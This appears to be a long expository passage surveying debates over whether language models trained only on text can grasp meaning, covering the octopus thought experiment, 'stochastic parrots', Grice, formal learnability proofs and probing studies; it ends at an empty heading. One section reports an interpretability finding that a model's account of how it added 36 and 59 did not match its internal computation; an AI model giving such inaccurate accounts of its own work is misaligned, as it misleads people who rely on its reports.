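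Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, goes further and compares O to an astronomer. Astronomers once had to predict the movements of the planets without knowing what caused them, and several incorrect theories fitted the observations. Copernicus's first models predicted these movements less accurately than the best models with the Earth at the centre. Preferring simpler theories can help astronomers pick the right one, and Guerzhoy suggests that O could adopt the simplest theory of the world above the sea that explains the messages.

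This would help O choose between theories with different structures. It wouldn't help with the swap of coconuts and mangoes, because the two versions are equally simple. The astronomers could also see the lights in the sky that their theories were about. In one of Guerzhoy's teaching questions, O has a similar advantage because it can feel the tide and could notice that certain words appear on the cable at particular states of the tide. Guerzhoy calls this "cheating", and asks whether numbers such as π could help in the same way if the octopus could observe only the cable.

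Bender and Koller also support step 3 with evidence about children, because people often say that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned an object's name from a person attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Babies learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart by interacting with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

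This is good evidence about children, but it's hard to apply to machines. Telling speech sounds apart is a matter of form, so the Mandarin experiment suggests that babies need other people even to learn form. Language models learn the forms of a language very well without that help. If babies and models learn form so differently, we can't assume that they learn meaning in the same way.

### How the predictions turned out

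In December 2019 Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear emergency. When they asked for help, the output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote the opening of a story in which a survivalist begins to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. In another it was to strap the sticks to the chest, and in a third to place them overhead, at which point "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear". For the prompt "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. Bender and Koller wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

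That prediction failed within months. By July 2020, as Michael reports, the blogger Gwern Branwen had tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, which had then been trained only to predict text. It got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Guerzhoy points to a later experiment in which even small models learned to add whole numbers. He thinks Bender and Koller underestimated how much a learner's built-in preferences could help it form a correct model of what the data describe.

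Arithmetic may be an especially favourable case for the octopus, because numbers aren't on A's island in the way that coconuts are. O can count pulses on the cable just as well as A can count coconuts. Bender and Koller treat arithmetic as a world outside the text, which a reader has to map the text onto. The success with sums refutes what they said about arithmetic, but it doesn't show that O could identify a coconut.

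The advice about the bear is harder to interpret. The story was supposed to be about coping with something new, but Michael notes that Branwen had to design the prompt carefully and that GPT-3 may have been roughly recalling official wildlife advice from its training text.

But by the same standard, GPT-2's bad advice is weak evidence for Bender and Koller. Michael calls their test "out-of-task". GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins with a man shouting about a bear may well continue with something silly. What people write can also differ systematically from what is true. For example, "pigs fly" is probably a more common phrase than "pigs walk". A model might have the relevant information and still not produce it unless the prompt makes a correct answer the likely continuation.

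Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears without special prompting. But most of them have also learned from images and from people's ratings, so Bender and Koller's thesis doesn't apply to them. Among the documented answers, GPT-3's are a fairer test of the thesis.

The remaining performance claim is that a text-only learner would fail some "sufficiently sensitive" test. No list of successes can refute this, because the learner might still fail a test it hasn't taken. So it matters what reason we have to expect a failure.

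Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that an octopus that has heard only A and B couldn't cope with much that is new. They ask us to imagine that O has instead spent 20 years tapping the transatlantic internet cable. They think O could then give a reasonably creative answer about the sticks, though it still couldn't recognise a bear.

Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant to their principle. They add that people constantly have new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But O has a third option besides understanding and memorising, which is to learn general procedures. A child who has learned to carry the one can add any two numbers between 0 and 99 without memorising all 10,000 sums. In the story, O already generalises from mangoes to coconuts.

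I think Michael offers a better reason to expect trouble. O only listens, so it learns which messages go together without being able to test why. If something A rarely mentioned, such as bears, suddenly becomes common, the patterns O relied on may no longer hold. Similarly, if programmers prefer certain examples, a learner trained on unit tests might not be able to separate what programs do from what programmers like to check. Guerzhoy accepts that an octopus which can't influence its observations may learn more slowly, but notes that Kepler, too, worked largely from data someone else had collected. Michael's argument predicts that text-only models will make certain mistakes, but doesn't show that those mistakes are inevitable.

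### If the octopus never failed

Suppose O answers every message as well as B would, including the ones about catapults. Step 5 then implies that O knows what the words mean. Anyone who keeps the meaning claim must reject step 5 and say that perfect conversation is possible without knowing what the words mean.

Bender and Koller consider a choice like this when they discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any sentences paired with their translations. They concede that if these programs became as accurate as programs trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it could instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may well be true, but if someone responds to every success in this way, no success could count against the argument.

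Michael warns about this kind of "grand excuse" but explains why it can be reasonable to doubt a test. The Winograd Schema Challenge uses sentences with ambiguous pronouns to test common sense. At a symposium in 2015, someone asked one of its proposers, Leora Morgenstern, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the challenge would not be the test they had thought it was. Systems later scored over 90 percent, and researchers found flaws that made the questions easier than intended. The doubt was justified in this case, but people had to find the flaws to show that.

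On Michael's reading, the octopus story was not meant as a test to run on a model. Bender wrote in the online discussion that the point is what O's input lacks, not whether O could fool A. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that the story, if treated as a test of understanding, has severe drawbacks similar to those of the Turing test, which is compatible with Michael's reading.

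Sahlgren and Carlsson would drop the claim about meaning. They argue that "real" understanding needn't concern us if it makes no difference to what a system does. This seems to dismiss reference too quickly, since Luke's message about Peano differs in meaning from the ants' track even though the two look the same.

### The Thai library

Bender later proposed another thought experiment, set in the National Library of Thailand. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) describes a person who knows neither Thai nor its alphabet and is shut in a library full of Thai books. According to the argument, this person could never work out what the words mean, because nothing connects the words to things in the world. For a fair comparison with a text-only model, we should also suppose that the books have no pictures and no passages in another language.

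The library thought experiment isolates the claim about meaning much better than the octopus does, because it involves nobody to fool and no emergency to deal with. Readers can also easily imagine themselves in the model's place. But the person reading the Thai books already has a first language and a lifetime of experience, which a new language model doesn't have. That person's task is like the easier version of Harnad's dictionary puzzle, which Harnad thought was perhaps solvable.

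The reader could begin with the page numbers, which go up by one on every page and so would reveal the digits. With the digits, the reader could find multiplication tables in a school textbook and work out the signs for "times" and "equals". A table with twelve rows, most of them ending in 30 or 31, is probably a calendar. This would be slow, and the reader might never learn the word for "lavender", but with a whole library and unlimited time, it is hard to rule out.

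A defender of the argument can answer that all of this relies on knowing what books and calendars are. That's correct, but it means that neither the reader's progress nor their confusion on the first day shows whether a language model could do the same. A model doesn't learn by puzzling over symbols in a library, so what seems hopeless to a person may not be a good guide to what training on trillions of tokens can extract.

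### What happens inside the octopus

In lecture slides, Bender (2026) still concludes from the octopus story that an intelligent learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. One possible reply is that those patterns may include internal states that represent things outside language. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that this is strictly a different question from Bender and Koller's, which was about understanding. But the story is usually taken to count against representation too, on the grounds that O lacks the right causal or informational connections to coconuts.

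Bender and Koller considered whether a model's internal representations could themselves be meanings. They answered that the representations capture similarity between words but have no interpretation, so they can't be conventional meanings. They also argued that the representations can't be communicative intents, because they aren't enough to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute the claim that the representations have no interpretation. Many human speakers would also fail the catapult test.

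*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes no position on whether O represents the catapult. O carries information about the catapult, because it can predict what A and B will say about it. But the story doesn't specify whether O has an internal state that stands for the catapult and influences those predictions, whether the structure of that state matches the structure of the catapult, or whether some process of optimisation shaped O to keep track of such things. Theories of representation differ on which of these conditions matter, and readers who feel sure that O has no idea what a catapult is may be filling in the missing details themselves. Researchers can check some of these details in a language model by examining its internals.

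## "Stochastic parrots" and communicative intent

Bender and Koller's argument reached a much wider public through the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote mostly about other problems with ever larger language models, such as their energy use and the biases in text from the web. But they also called a language model a stochastic parrot, describing it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning".

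Together with their explanation of why the output seems to make sense, this amounts to three claims:

- Recombination: a model puts together pieces of text from its training data.
- No meaning: it does this without reference to what the text means.
- Coherence from the reader: the output seems coherent because people make sense of it.

The claim that language models only repeat text is separate from the claim that they mean nothing by it, though people often accept or reject the two together. A couple at a wedding may repeat their vows word for word after the registrar and still mean them, while a program that strings random syllables together produces something new without meaning anything by it.

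### How Bender and Mitchell explain the phrase

Bender and Margaret Mitchell, two of the paper's four authors, both published clarifications in 2026 (Salvaggio, 2026). In a March post, Mitchell explains that a stochastic parrot reproduces small spans of text that are likely to continue what came before, rather than whole passages. Mitchell applies the phrase only to language models, not to the larger AI systems that developers build around them. According to Mitchell, the phrase was meant to name a mistake in reasoning, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent program must be intelligent.

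Bender makes a similar point in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, calling the phrase a way "to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that "AI" covers unrelated technologies, from chess programs to software that predicts protein shapes, so applying the phrase to AI in general would make little sense on her view. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) ask writers to credit actions to the people who use a system rather than to the system.

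Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, want "stochastic parrots" to be a precise description of how language models work. They object to people who use the phrase only to counter hype, and to people who think better models have made the criticism obsolete.

Mitchell's version of the recombination claim is easy to accept but may be uninformative. If a "small span" can be a single word, everyone who writes English recombines spans they have seen before. The claim becomes interesting when it addresses how a model chooses the next span.

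### Does a model only recombine text?

The parrot description fits n-gram models, an older kind of language model, almost literally. An n-gram model stores how often short sequences of words occur and uses those counts to pick the next word. Bender and colleagues mention one for English that held 1.8 trillion sequences. Suppose such a model uses only the previous four words and has to finish a couplet. The first line ends in "grab it", and the second so far reads "His hunger was like a starving". The model has no way to find a rhyme, because "grab it" is too far back.

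Newer models can use much more of the preceding text, as Bender and colleagues knew. But such a model could still choose each word only because it follows well from the earlier ones and, in a rhyming poem, look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who worked at Anthropic, tested whether the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku works this way in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model's internal processing. This network has 30 million "features", many of which become active for something recognisable, such as a particular word or idea. The researchers used the features to form hypotheses, then tested those hypotheses by intervening on the original model.

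Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the matching word in 70% of cases.

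The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts activated many of the same features, including some for smallness and some for opposites. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. They had to activate the new features six times as strongly as normal, and English had a special status as the default language for output. But the model clearly doesn't keep a separate set of phrases for each language.

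In another example, one feature helps the model add numbers ending in 6 and 9, such as 36 + 59. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in an academic citation. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which would not have happened if the model had memorised the citation.

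These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been post-trained, so the experiments don't show whether pre-training on text would have produced these features by itself.

The same study includes an output that fits the parrot description quite well. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. Internally, the model had instead estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to imitate explanations of adding as two separate skills.

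### A proof that nobody had written

New mathematics is a harder test of recombination because the training data can't contain the answer. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several different checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

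Claude's part in the proof is very hard to describe as haphazard stitching. The proof does recombine familiar elements, in that it uses the vocabulary of Lean, just as a new novel uses old words. But each step has to follow from what came before, not just look plausible, and together the steps have to reach the theorem. A checker can reject the bad steps, but someone or something still has to find the good ones among an astronomical number of alternatives. Alpöge supplied some of the direction, so the proof wasn't Claude's achievement alone.

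Claude may have found the proof without knowing what it was about. A proof in Lean is correct if it follows formal rules, and the checking programs apply those rules without knowing what a prime number is. Searle could do the checking by hand in the Chinese room, given enough time. A critic can therefore accept that Claude is extraordinarily good at finding valid sequences of symbols and still deny that the symbols mean anything to it.

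A defender might answer that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a system could hardly find one without internal states that represent numbers. That may be right, but the correctness of the proof doesn't show that Claude has such states. Researchers would need to find them and show that Claude used them in the search.

People can also have a proof without understanding it. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

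Nobody can see or touch a prime number, so a model's lack of senses is a weaker objection in mathematics. But success in mathematics, like GPT-3's sums, is little evidence about whether a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

The features shared across languages bear more directly on the claim about meaning. "Small" and its Chinese translation have no characters in common, so a feature that responds to both is tracking something other than spelling. In one of the rhyming experiments, the researchers activated the "rabbit" feature and the line ended with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature carried information about the animal as well as the word. But patterns in text might be enough to produce such features, and the octopus could have them too. Whether these features are about small things or rabbits depends on what gives an internal state its content.

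### What readers add

People read meaning into text that has none, as with the ants' track about Peano. Bender and colleagues argue that our command of language shapes how we perceive any text, whatever produced it. Vague horoscopes and small talk can seem much more apt than they are because the reader fills in the gaps.

The coherence of the Riemann proof, however, was already in the output and can't have come from its readers. The proof has 17 million lines, and a person reading one line every second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. Programs that make no allowances for what the writer probably meant were the first to check it thoroughly, and they found that every step fitted.

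Readers may also assume that a model's text has a speaker, because we usually take a text to be someone telling us something and expect that person to answer for it. Bender and colleagues think fluent output is risky because there is no such person behind it. They say that a language model's text isn't grounded in communicative intent, and couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

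Salvaggio considers the objection that much of the text on the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data preserve the form of these exchanges but not the intent behind them. Bender and colleagues' argument is also less convincing for models with post-training, because people read and judge those models' answers. This doesn't show that the models have communicative intentions, only that an argument about pre-training can't rule them out.

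### Grice's account of speaker meaning

What would a model need in order to have such an intention? The philosopher Paul Grice gave the most influential account of what it is to mean something by an utterance, in 1957. In the basic case, where a speaker wants to inform someone, the speaker means that *p* if they intend:

1. the listener to believe that *p*;
2. the listener to recognise that the speaker intends this;
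3. this recognition to be part of the listener's reason for believing that *p*.

Ana's note about the milk meets all three conditions. She wants Ben to believe that the milk is sour, she wants him to see that she is telling him so, and she expects him to believe it partly because she is telling him. If she had left the open carton beside Ben's bed, he might have smelled it and come to the same belief. But Ana wouldn't have told him anything, because the smell would have convinced him even if he thought she had left it there by accident.

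Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether dogs can eat grapes, and it answers, "No, grapes can poison dogs." To meet the first condition, the chatbot would need a state that functions as the aim of getting the user to believe this. The planned rhymes show that a model can settle on a target in advance and choose words that lead to it. But that target is a word at the end of a line, whereas an intention to inform aims at what someone else believes.

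The other two conditions require the model to track how the user interprets its answer. Researchers could look for an internal state that represents whether the user will read the answer as sincere advice or as part of a story, change that state, and see whether the model rewords its answer accordingly. This experiment would come much closer to testing Grice's conditions than a test of whether the answer is true.

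Grice's account may also be too demanding. Three-year-olds routinely tell people things, although many fail standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. If they mean what they say, a simpler intention must be enough for meaning, and a model might meet that requirement more easily.

### Whose intention is it?

According to interpretationism, a system has an intention if attributing that intention to it is a good way to predict what it does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein consider this view alongside one that requires suitable internal representations. They argue that language models have robust internal representations, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and intentions require.

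The chatbot's advice about grapes shows how the predictive test would work. If the user replies, "So just a few, then?", the hypothesis that the model intends to inform them predicts that it will correct the misunderstanding, as a good chatbot usually does. A thermostat also behaves as if it wants the room to be warm, but saying so adds nothing because "it switches on below 19 degrees" predicts everything it does, whereas no rule that simple predicts a chatbot's replies.

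A more serious rival hypothesis is that the chatbot produces what a helpful person would write. This predicts the same correction about the grapes without assuming that the model intends to inform anyone. To choose between the two hypotheses, we need cases where their predictions differ, and the question about adding 36 and 59 may be one. Imitation predicts the schoolbook answer, which the model gave. But people also give false accounts of how they did something while sincerely trying to explain it, so this example doesn't decide between the hypotheses.

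On the opposing view, an intention needs a mind with purposes of its own. Salvaggio argues that a model has no specific message to send and that its text mediates the intent of the company that built it. This could be true even if nobody at the company ever thought about this user's dog. The makers of a pocket calculator never thought about 3,847 × 29, but it displays 111,563 because they designed it to give correct products. Nobody needs to credit the calculator with an intention. A company could likewise intend its chatbot to answer questions truthfully without having any particular answer in mind.

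It is hard to say what makes a purpose a system's own. A purpose can be one's own even if it came from elsewhere, since people get many of theirs from evolution and their parents. Perhaps the system must have something at stake. But a bored call-centre worker who doesn't care whether a customer believes her can still tell him when the shop opens. Defenders of this view need to explain why she means what she says and a chatbot giving the same opening hours does not. They could point out that she has many other purposes and that her employer or the customer can hold her to what she said. Those differences are real, but they concern her life as a whole and her place among other people more than what happens when she produces the sentence.

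If models have no communicative intentions, nothing they write expresses a meaning of their own under Bender and Koller's definition. The models' words might still refer to things, since some philosophers hold that a word's history in a community can fix what it refers to.

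## What text can reveal in principle: formal results and computer programs

Bender and Koller's argument relies on the premise that form carries too little information for a learner to work out meaning. Whether that is true depends on the language and on what people write in it. Some researchers have therefore replaced the octopus with a mathematical learner and English with a tiny formal language, to prove what the learner could find out. Others have trained models on computer programs, because a program's meaning can be stated exactly.

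### Learning from assertions

Unit tests contain assertions, such as the Python line `assert x == 3`. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, so a large collection of code indirectly reveals which expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a learner could acquire from this information alone.

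The learner gets far more help than real code provides. It can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, and the answer is always correct. This is called an assertion query. An expression's context is the text on either side of it, so in `2+2+4` the context of `2+2` is the `+4` that follows.

The learner's task is what Merrill and colleagues call emulation. Let $v(e, c)$ be the value of expression *e* in context *c*. For each expression, the learner makes a finite number of queries and stores a representation $r(e)$, without knowing which context the expression will later appear in. A separate procedure *d*, which can't make queries, then compares two representations. The learner emulates the language if, for all expressions that make sense in a context,

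$$d(r(e_1), r(e_2), c) = \text{same} \iff v(e_1, c) = v(e_2, c)$$

Whether this is possible depends on the language. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense. Arithmetic is strongly transparent, for example, because `2+6` equals 8 wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues prove that a single learner can emulate every strongly transparent language.

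In the proof, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, stops at the first one with the same value as the expression, and stores that string's position in the list. If the symbols are the ten digits and the plus sign, the list starts with 0 through 9, then +, 00, 01. For both `2+2` and `3+1`, the learner stops at `4`, the fifth string. For `7+5`, it stops at `12`, the 25th. The procedure *d* only has to check whether two positions match. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself.

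### A secret number

Variables break strong transparency, because `x` can be 3 in one program and 8 in another. Pronouns do the same in English. For their negative theorem, Merrill and colleagues use programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 1000 < M
print(leq())
```

*M* stands for a number that never appears in the code. It is the same in every program of the language and may be infinite. Other programs have a different whole number in place of 1000, or end with `print(True)`. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` well enough to tell whether they have the same value in each of these programs.

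Suppose the learner tries 5, 80 and 1000, and the two expressions have the same value each time. This would happen if *M* were infinite, but also if *M* were 1001. The two cases differ only from 1001 onwards, since 1001 is not less than 1001. If the values also match at 1001, *M* could still be 1002. Whenever the learner stops, some finite *M* would have given the same answers as an infinite one, so no learner can emulate every language in this family.

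The proof is sound, but the difficulty has little to do with text. Asking whether `leq()` equals `True` reveals what the program prints, so a learner who could run these programs on a computer but not look up *M* would have the same problem. Checking finitely many cases can't settle infinitely many without some prior expectation about the answer. Merrill and colleagues note that a learner who knew *M* could emulate the language. If the numbers in the programs had an upper limit, the learner could also find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries for a limit of one million.

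The theorem also sets a standard that few people would meet for English. The learner fails if it makes one mistake in one context, and it can't treat some values of *M* as more likely than others.

In other respects, the set-up is too generous. A text-only model can't ask questions and sees only what programmers chose to check, so the positive theorem doesn't show that a real model would learn arithmetic. The set-up also assumes that an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas what "that dog" refers to depends on where someone is pointing. Merrill and colleagues expect such features to make English harder to emulate, but they don't prove it.

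### Is emulating meaning the same as having it?

The arithmetic learner represents `2+2` by storing the position of another string. A second language could use the same strings, but with each string worth *n* in arithmetic referring to house number *n* on some street. Two strings would then refer to the same house exactly when they have the same value in arithmetic. The learner would therefore get the same answers and store the same representations, although one language is about numbers and the other is about houses.

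So emulation captures which expressions have the same value, but not what that value is. The swap between coconuts and mangoes showed the same limit. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system can't understand meaning if meaning is a matter of picking out objects in the world. They argued against the further claim that such a system couldn't even emulate understanding, and the positive theorem shows that this claim is false for at least some languages.

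### Which sentences follow from which

Ordinary English contains few explicit assertions, but what people choose to say next is also a clue to meaning. Someone who has said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the listener already knows. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used this idea to study entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is.

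They began with a very simple speaker, who picks at random from the sentences that are true. Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats, and the speaker knows only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". Here are the probabilities of four ways to say two sentences in a row, writing "one" and "two" for the last two sentences:

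| John's cats | two, one | two, two | one, two | one, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

After saying "two", the speaker is as likely to say "one" as to repeat "two". For this kind of speaker, these probabilities are equal exactly when the first sentence entails the second. After "one", the speaker is more likely to repeat "one" than to say "two", so "one" doesn't entail "two". A learner could discover this by counting sentences, without checking how many cats John has.

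Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Grice, whose account of speaker meaning came up earlier, also held that cooperative speakers try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues modelled speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the cost of saying it. For texts by such speakers, they argued that *x* entails *y* if and only if

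$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops there. Each side compares saying *y* with stopping. If *x* entails *y*, then saying *y* after *x* is as pointless as saying *y* twice, and it costs the same, so the two ratios match. An ideal language model, which knows the exact probability of every text, would therefore contain the information about which sentences entail which.

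A later erratum weakened the result, because the two sides can also match when *y* very nearly contradicts *x*. The test also requires a great deal of text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that a learner relying on counts would need about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to apply it to four-word sentences, and about ten million times as much for ten-word sentences. A language model might do better by generalising, but people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so training gives a model little reason to estimate $p(yy)$ accurately.

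The theorem concerns relations among sentences, so, like emulation, it doesn't settle what words refer to. But someone who thinks meaning consists of inferences among sentences would conclude that the text contains a large part of it.

### Real writers repeat themselves

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models, from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to a Llama 2 with 70 billion. They scored each sentence pair by subtracting the logarithm of the equation's right side from the logarithm of its left. The theory predicts a score near zero when the first sentence entails the second, and a higher score when the second adds something new.

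In all four collections of pairs written by crowd workers, the scores separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance and better than a comparison based on sentence length, but in the wrong direction. Entailed pairs had *higher* scores, so the models treated an entailed sentence as a likely continuation instead of a pointless one. Models that predicted text better also tended to do better on this reversed test.

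To find out why, the researchers looked for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. Two classifiers had to agree on each case, and the researchers then removed mistakes by hand. Such sentences made up 0.24% of Wikipedia and 1.88% of a collection of news articles, with reviews, books and other sources in between. By a conservative estimate, speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 22,000. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, as when a reviewer complains about finding a lemon in a beer and adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. People often lay out their reasons and then state what follows from them, which could explain the reversal.

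Some of the researchers' test sentences make it less likely that the results only reflect entailed sentences staying on the same topic. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", and both continuations reuse a name from the first sentence. The reversed test worked better than the original one here too. For sentences such as "I saw James or Olivia", however, the original direction worked better, and nobody has a theory that predicts which direction will apply. So these results are good evidence that the probabilities carry information about entailment, but weak support for the account of speakers behind the theorem.

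### How much of an intent is in the words?

Entailment belongs to conventional meaning, while Bender and Koller also wanted the learner to recover what a speaker intends. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculated an upper limit on this. Suppose half of all notes that say "The milk is sour" mean "Keep it out of your coffee" and the other half mean "It was your turn to shop". Someone who sees only the words can guess the right intent at most half the time, however much English they know. Writing *m* for the intended meaning, *u* for the utterance and *c* for the context, the uncertainty splits into two parts:

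$$H(m \mid u) = H(m \mid u, c) + I(m; c \mid u)$$

The left side is the uncertainty that remains after reading the words, which is one bit for the note. The right side is the sum of the uncertainty that remains even in context, which is zero here, and the information that only context can add, which is one bit. The larger the left side, the lower the limit on correct guesses.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. About a fifth of the lines leave out a pronoun such as "you", which viewers can work out from the scene. They trained classifiers to identify the intended pronoun from the activations of six models, each given one line at a time. The calculated limit on accuracy was about 93%. Choosing the pronoun in the line if there is one, and "I" otherwise, was 85% accurate, and none of the classifiers did much better.

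Despite the paper's title, this is a limit on interpreting isolated lines more than on learning from text. The same limit applied to the three of the six models that had also learned from images, and it would apply to a native speaker who saw only that line. The result therefore doesn't show that a reader trained on text is worse placed than anyone else given the same sentence. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model can normally read that. The result does show that a speaker's intent often isn't in the sentence, as Bender and Koller's "Napoleon" example already suggested.

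### A model trained on robot programs

Bender and Koller claimed that a model trained on Java code alone couldn't learn what the code does. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a related claim in a much simpler language. Its programs steer a robot called Karel around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles in some squares. The five instructions are move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

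The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Before each program, the training text gave five input-output examples, each showing a starting grid and the grid that the program turned it into, written as tokens. The text never showed the grid partway through a program. The researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters only to predict the next token of this text. When they gave it new pairs of grids, 92.4% of the programs it wrote were correct.

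They then tested whether the model kept track of the robot while writing. They trained probes to read from its activations which way the robot would be facing at that point, how far it would be from its starting square, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The most powerful probe scored 82.3%, averaged over the three. During the second half of training, the probe scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

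This doesn't yet show that the model tracked the robot. Its activations might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the model's activations but changed what the instructions meant, then trained new probes to find the robot's position under the new meanings. For example, "move, turn right, move" takes a robot that starts facing north to a square to the north-east. If left and right swap meanings, it ends up to the north-west. If the activations contained only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones, because the position can be worked out from the list equally well under either set of meanings.

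They did worse:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The large drops in the last column may partly reflect a harder task. Under the original meanings, two of the five instructions only handle markers, which the probe doesn't have to predict. In the reassigned version, four of the five turn the robot, which makes it harder to track. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison because the resulting paths are mirror images of the originals, but the drop there is under two points for the most powerful probe. Still, unequal difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the gaps were close to zero midway through training and grew as the model got better at writing programs.

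Jin and Rinard also checked whether the model was recalling grids from its training. No training program had fewer than six instructions, so the text never gave the result of running only the first one to five instructions. The most powerful probe still read the robot's direction correctly at least 86% of the time at each of those steps.

Together these results are good evidence that the model's activations contain information about the robot's situation, beyond a list of instructions. They don't show that the model uses this information to choose its next instruction. Jin and Rinard's control, which they call an intervention, changes the labels for the probe but not the model's activations. Researchers who studied a model of the board game Othello did change its activations.

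### What this means for the unit-test reply

Bender and Koller thought a learner could use unit tests only if its developer equipped it to interpret them. The pairs of grids in Jin and Rinard's text work much like unit tests, but nobody told the model that they were tests or gave it a built-in way to interpret them. It had a standard architecture and learned to use the pairs through ordinary training to predict the next token. This is strong evidence against Bender and Koller's condition.

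Their original claim was about code without any inputs or outputs, so this isn't evidence against it. The researchers also arranged the data helpfully, putting five correct examples in the same format before every program. Real code has far fewer tests, and some of them are wrong.

It is also unclear what the model's states are about. The grids are themselves strings of tokens, so the model could learn what "move" does from text alone. As with Java programs and their outputs, this leaves open whether text could connect a word to a physical object such as a coconut.

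### Predicting what ordinary code will do

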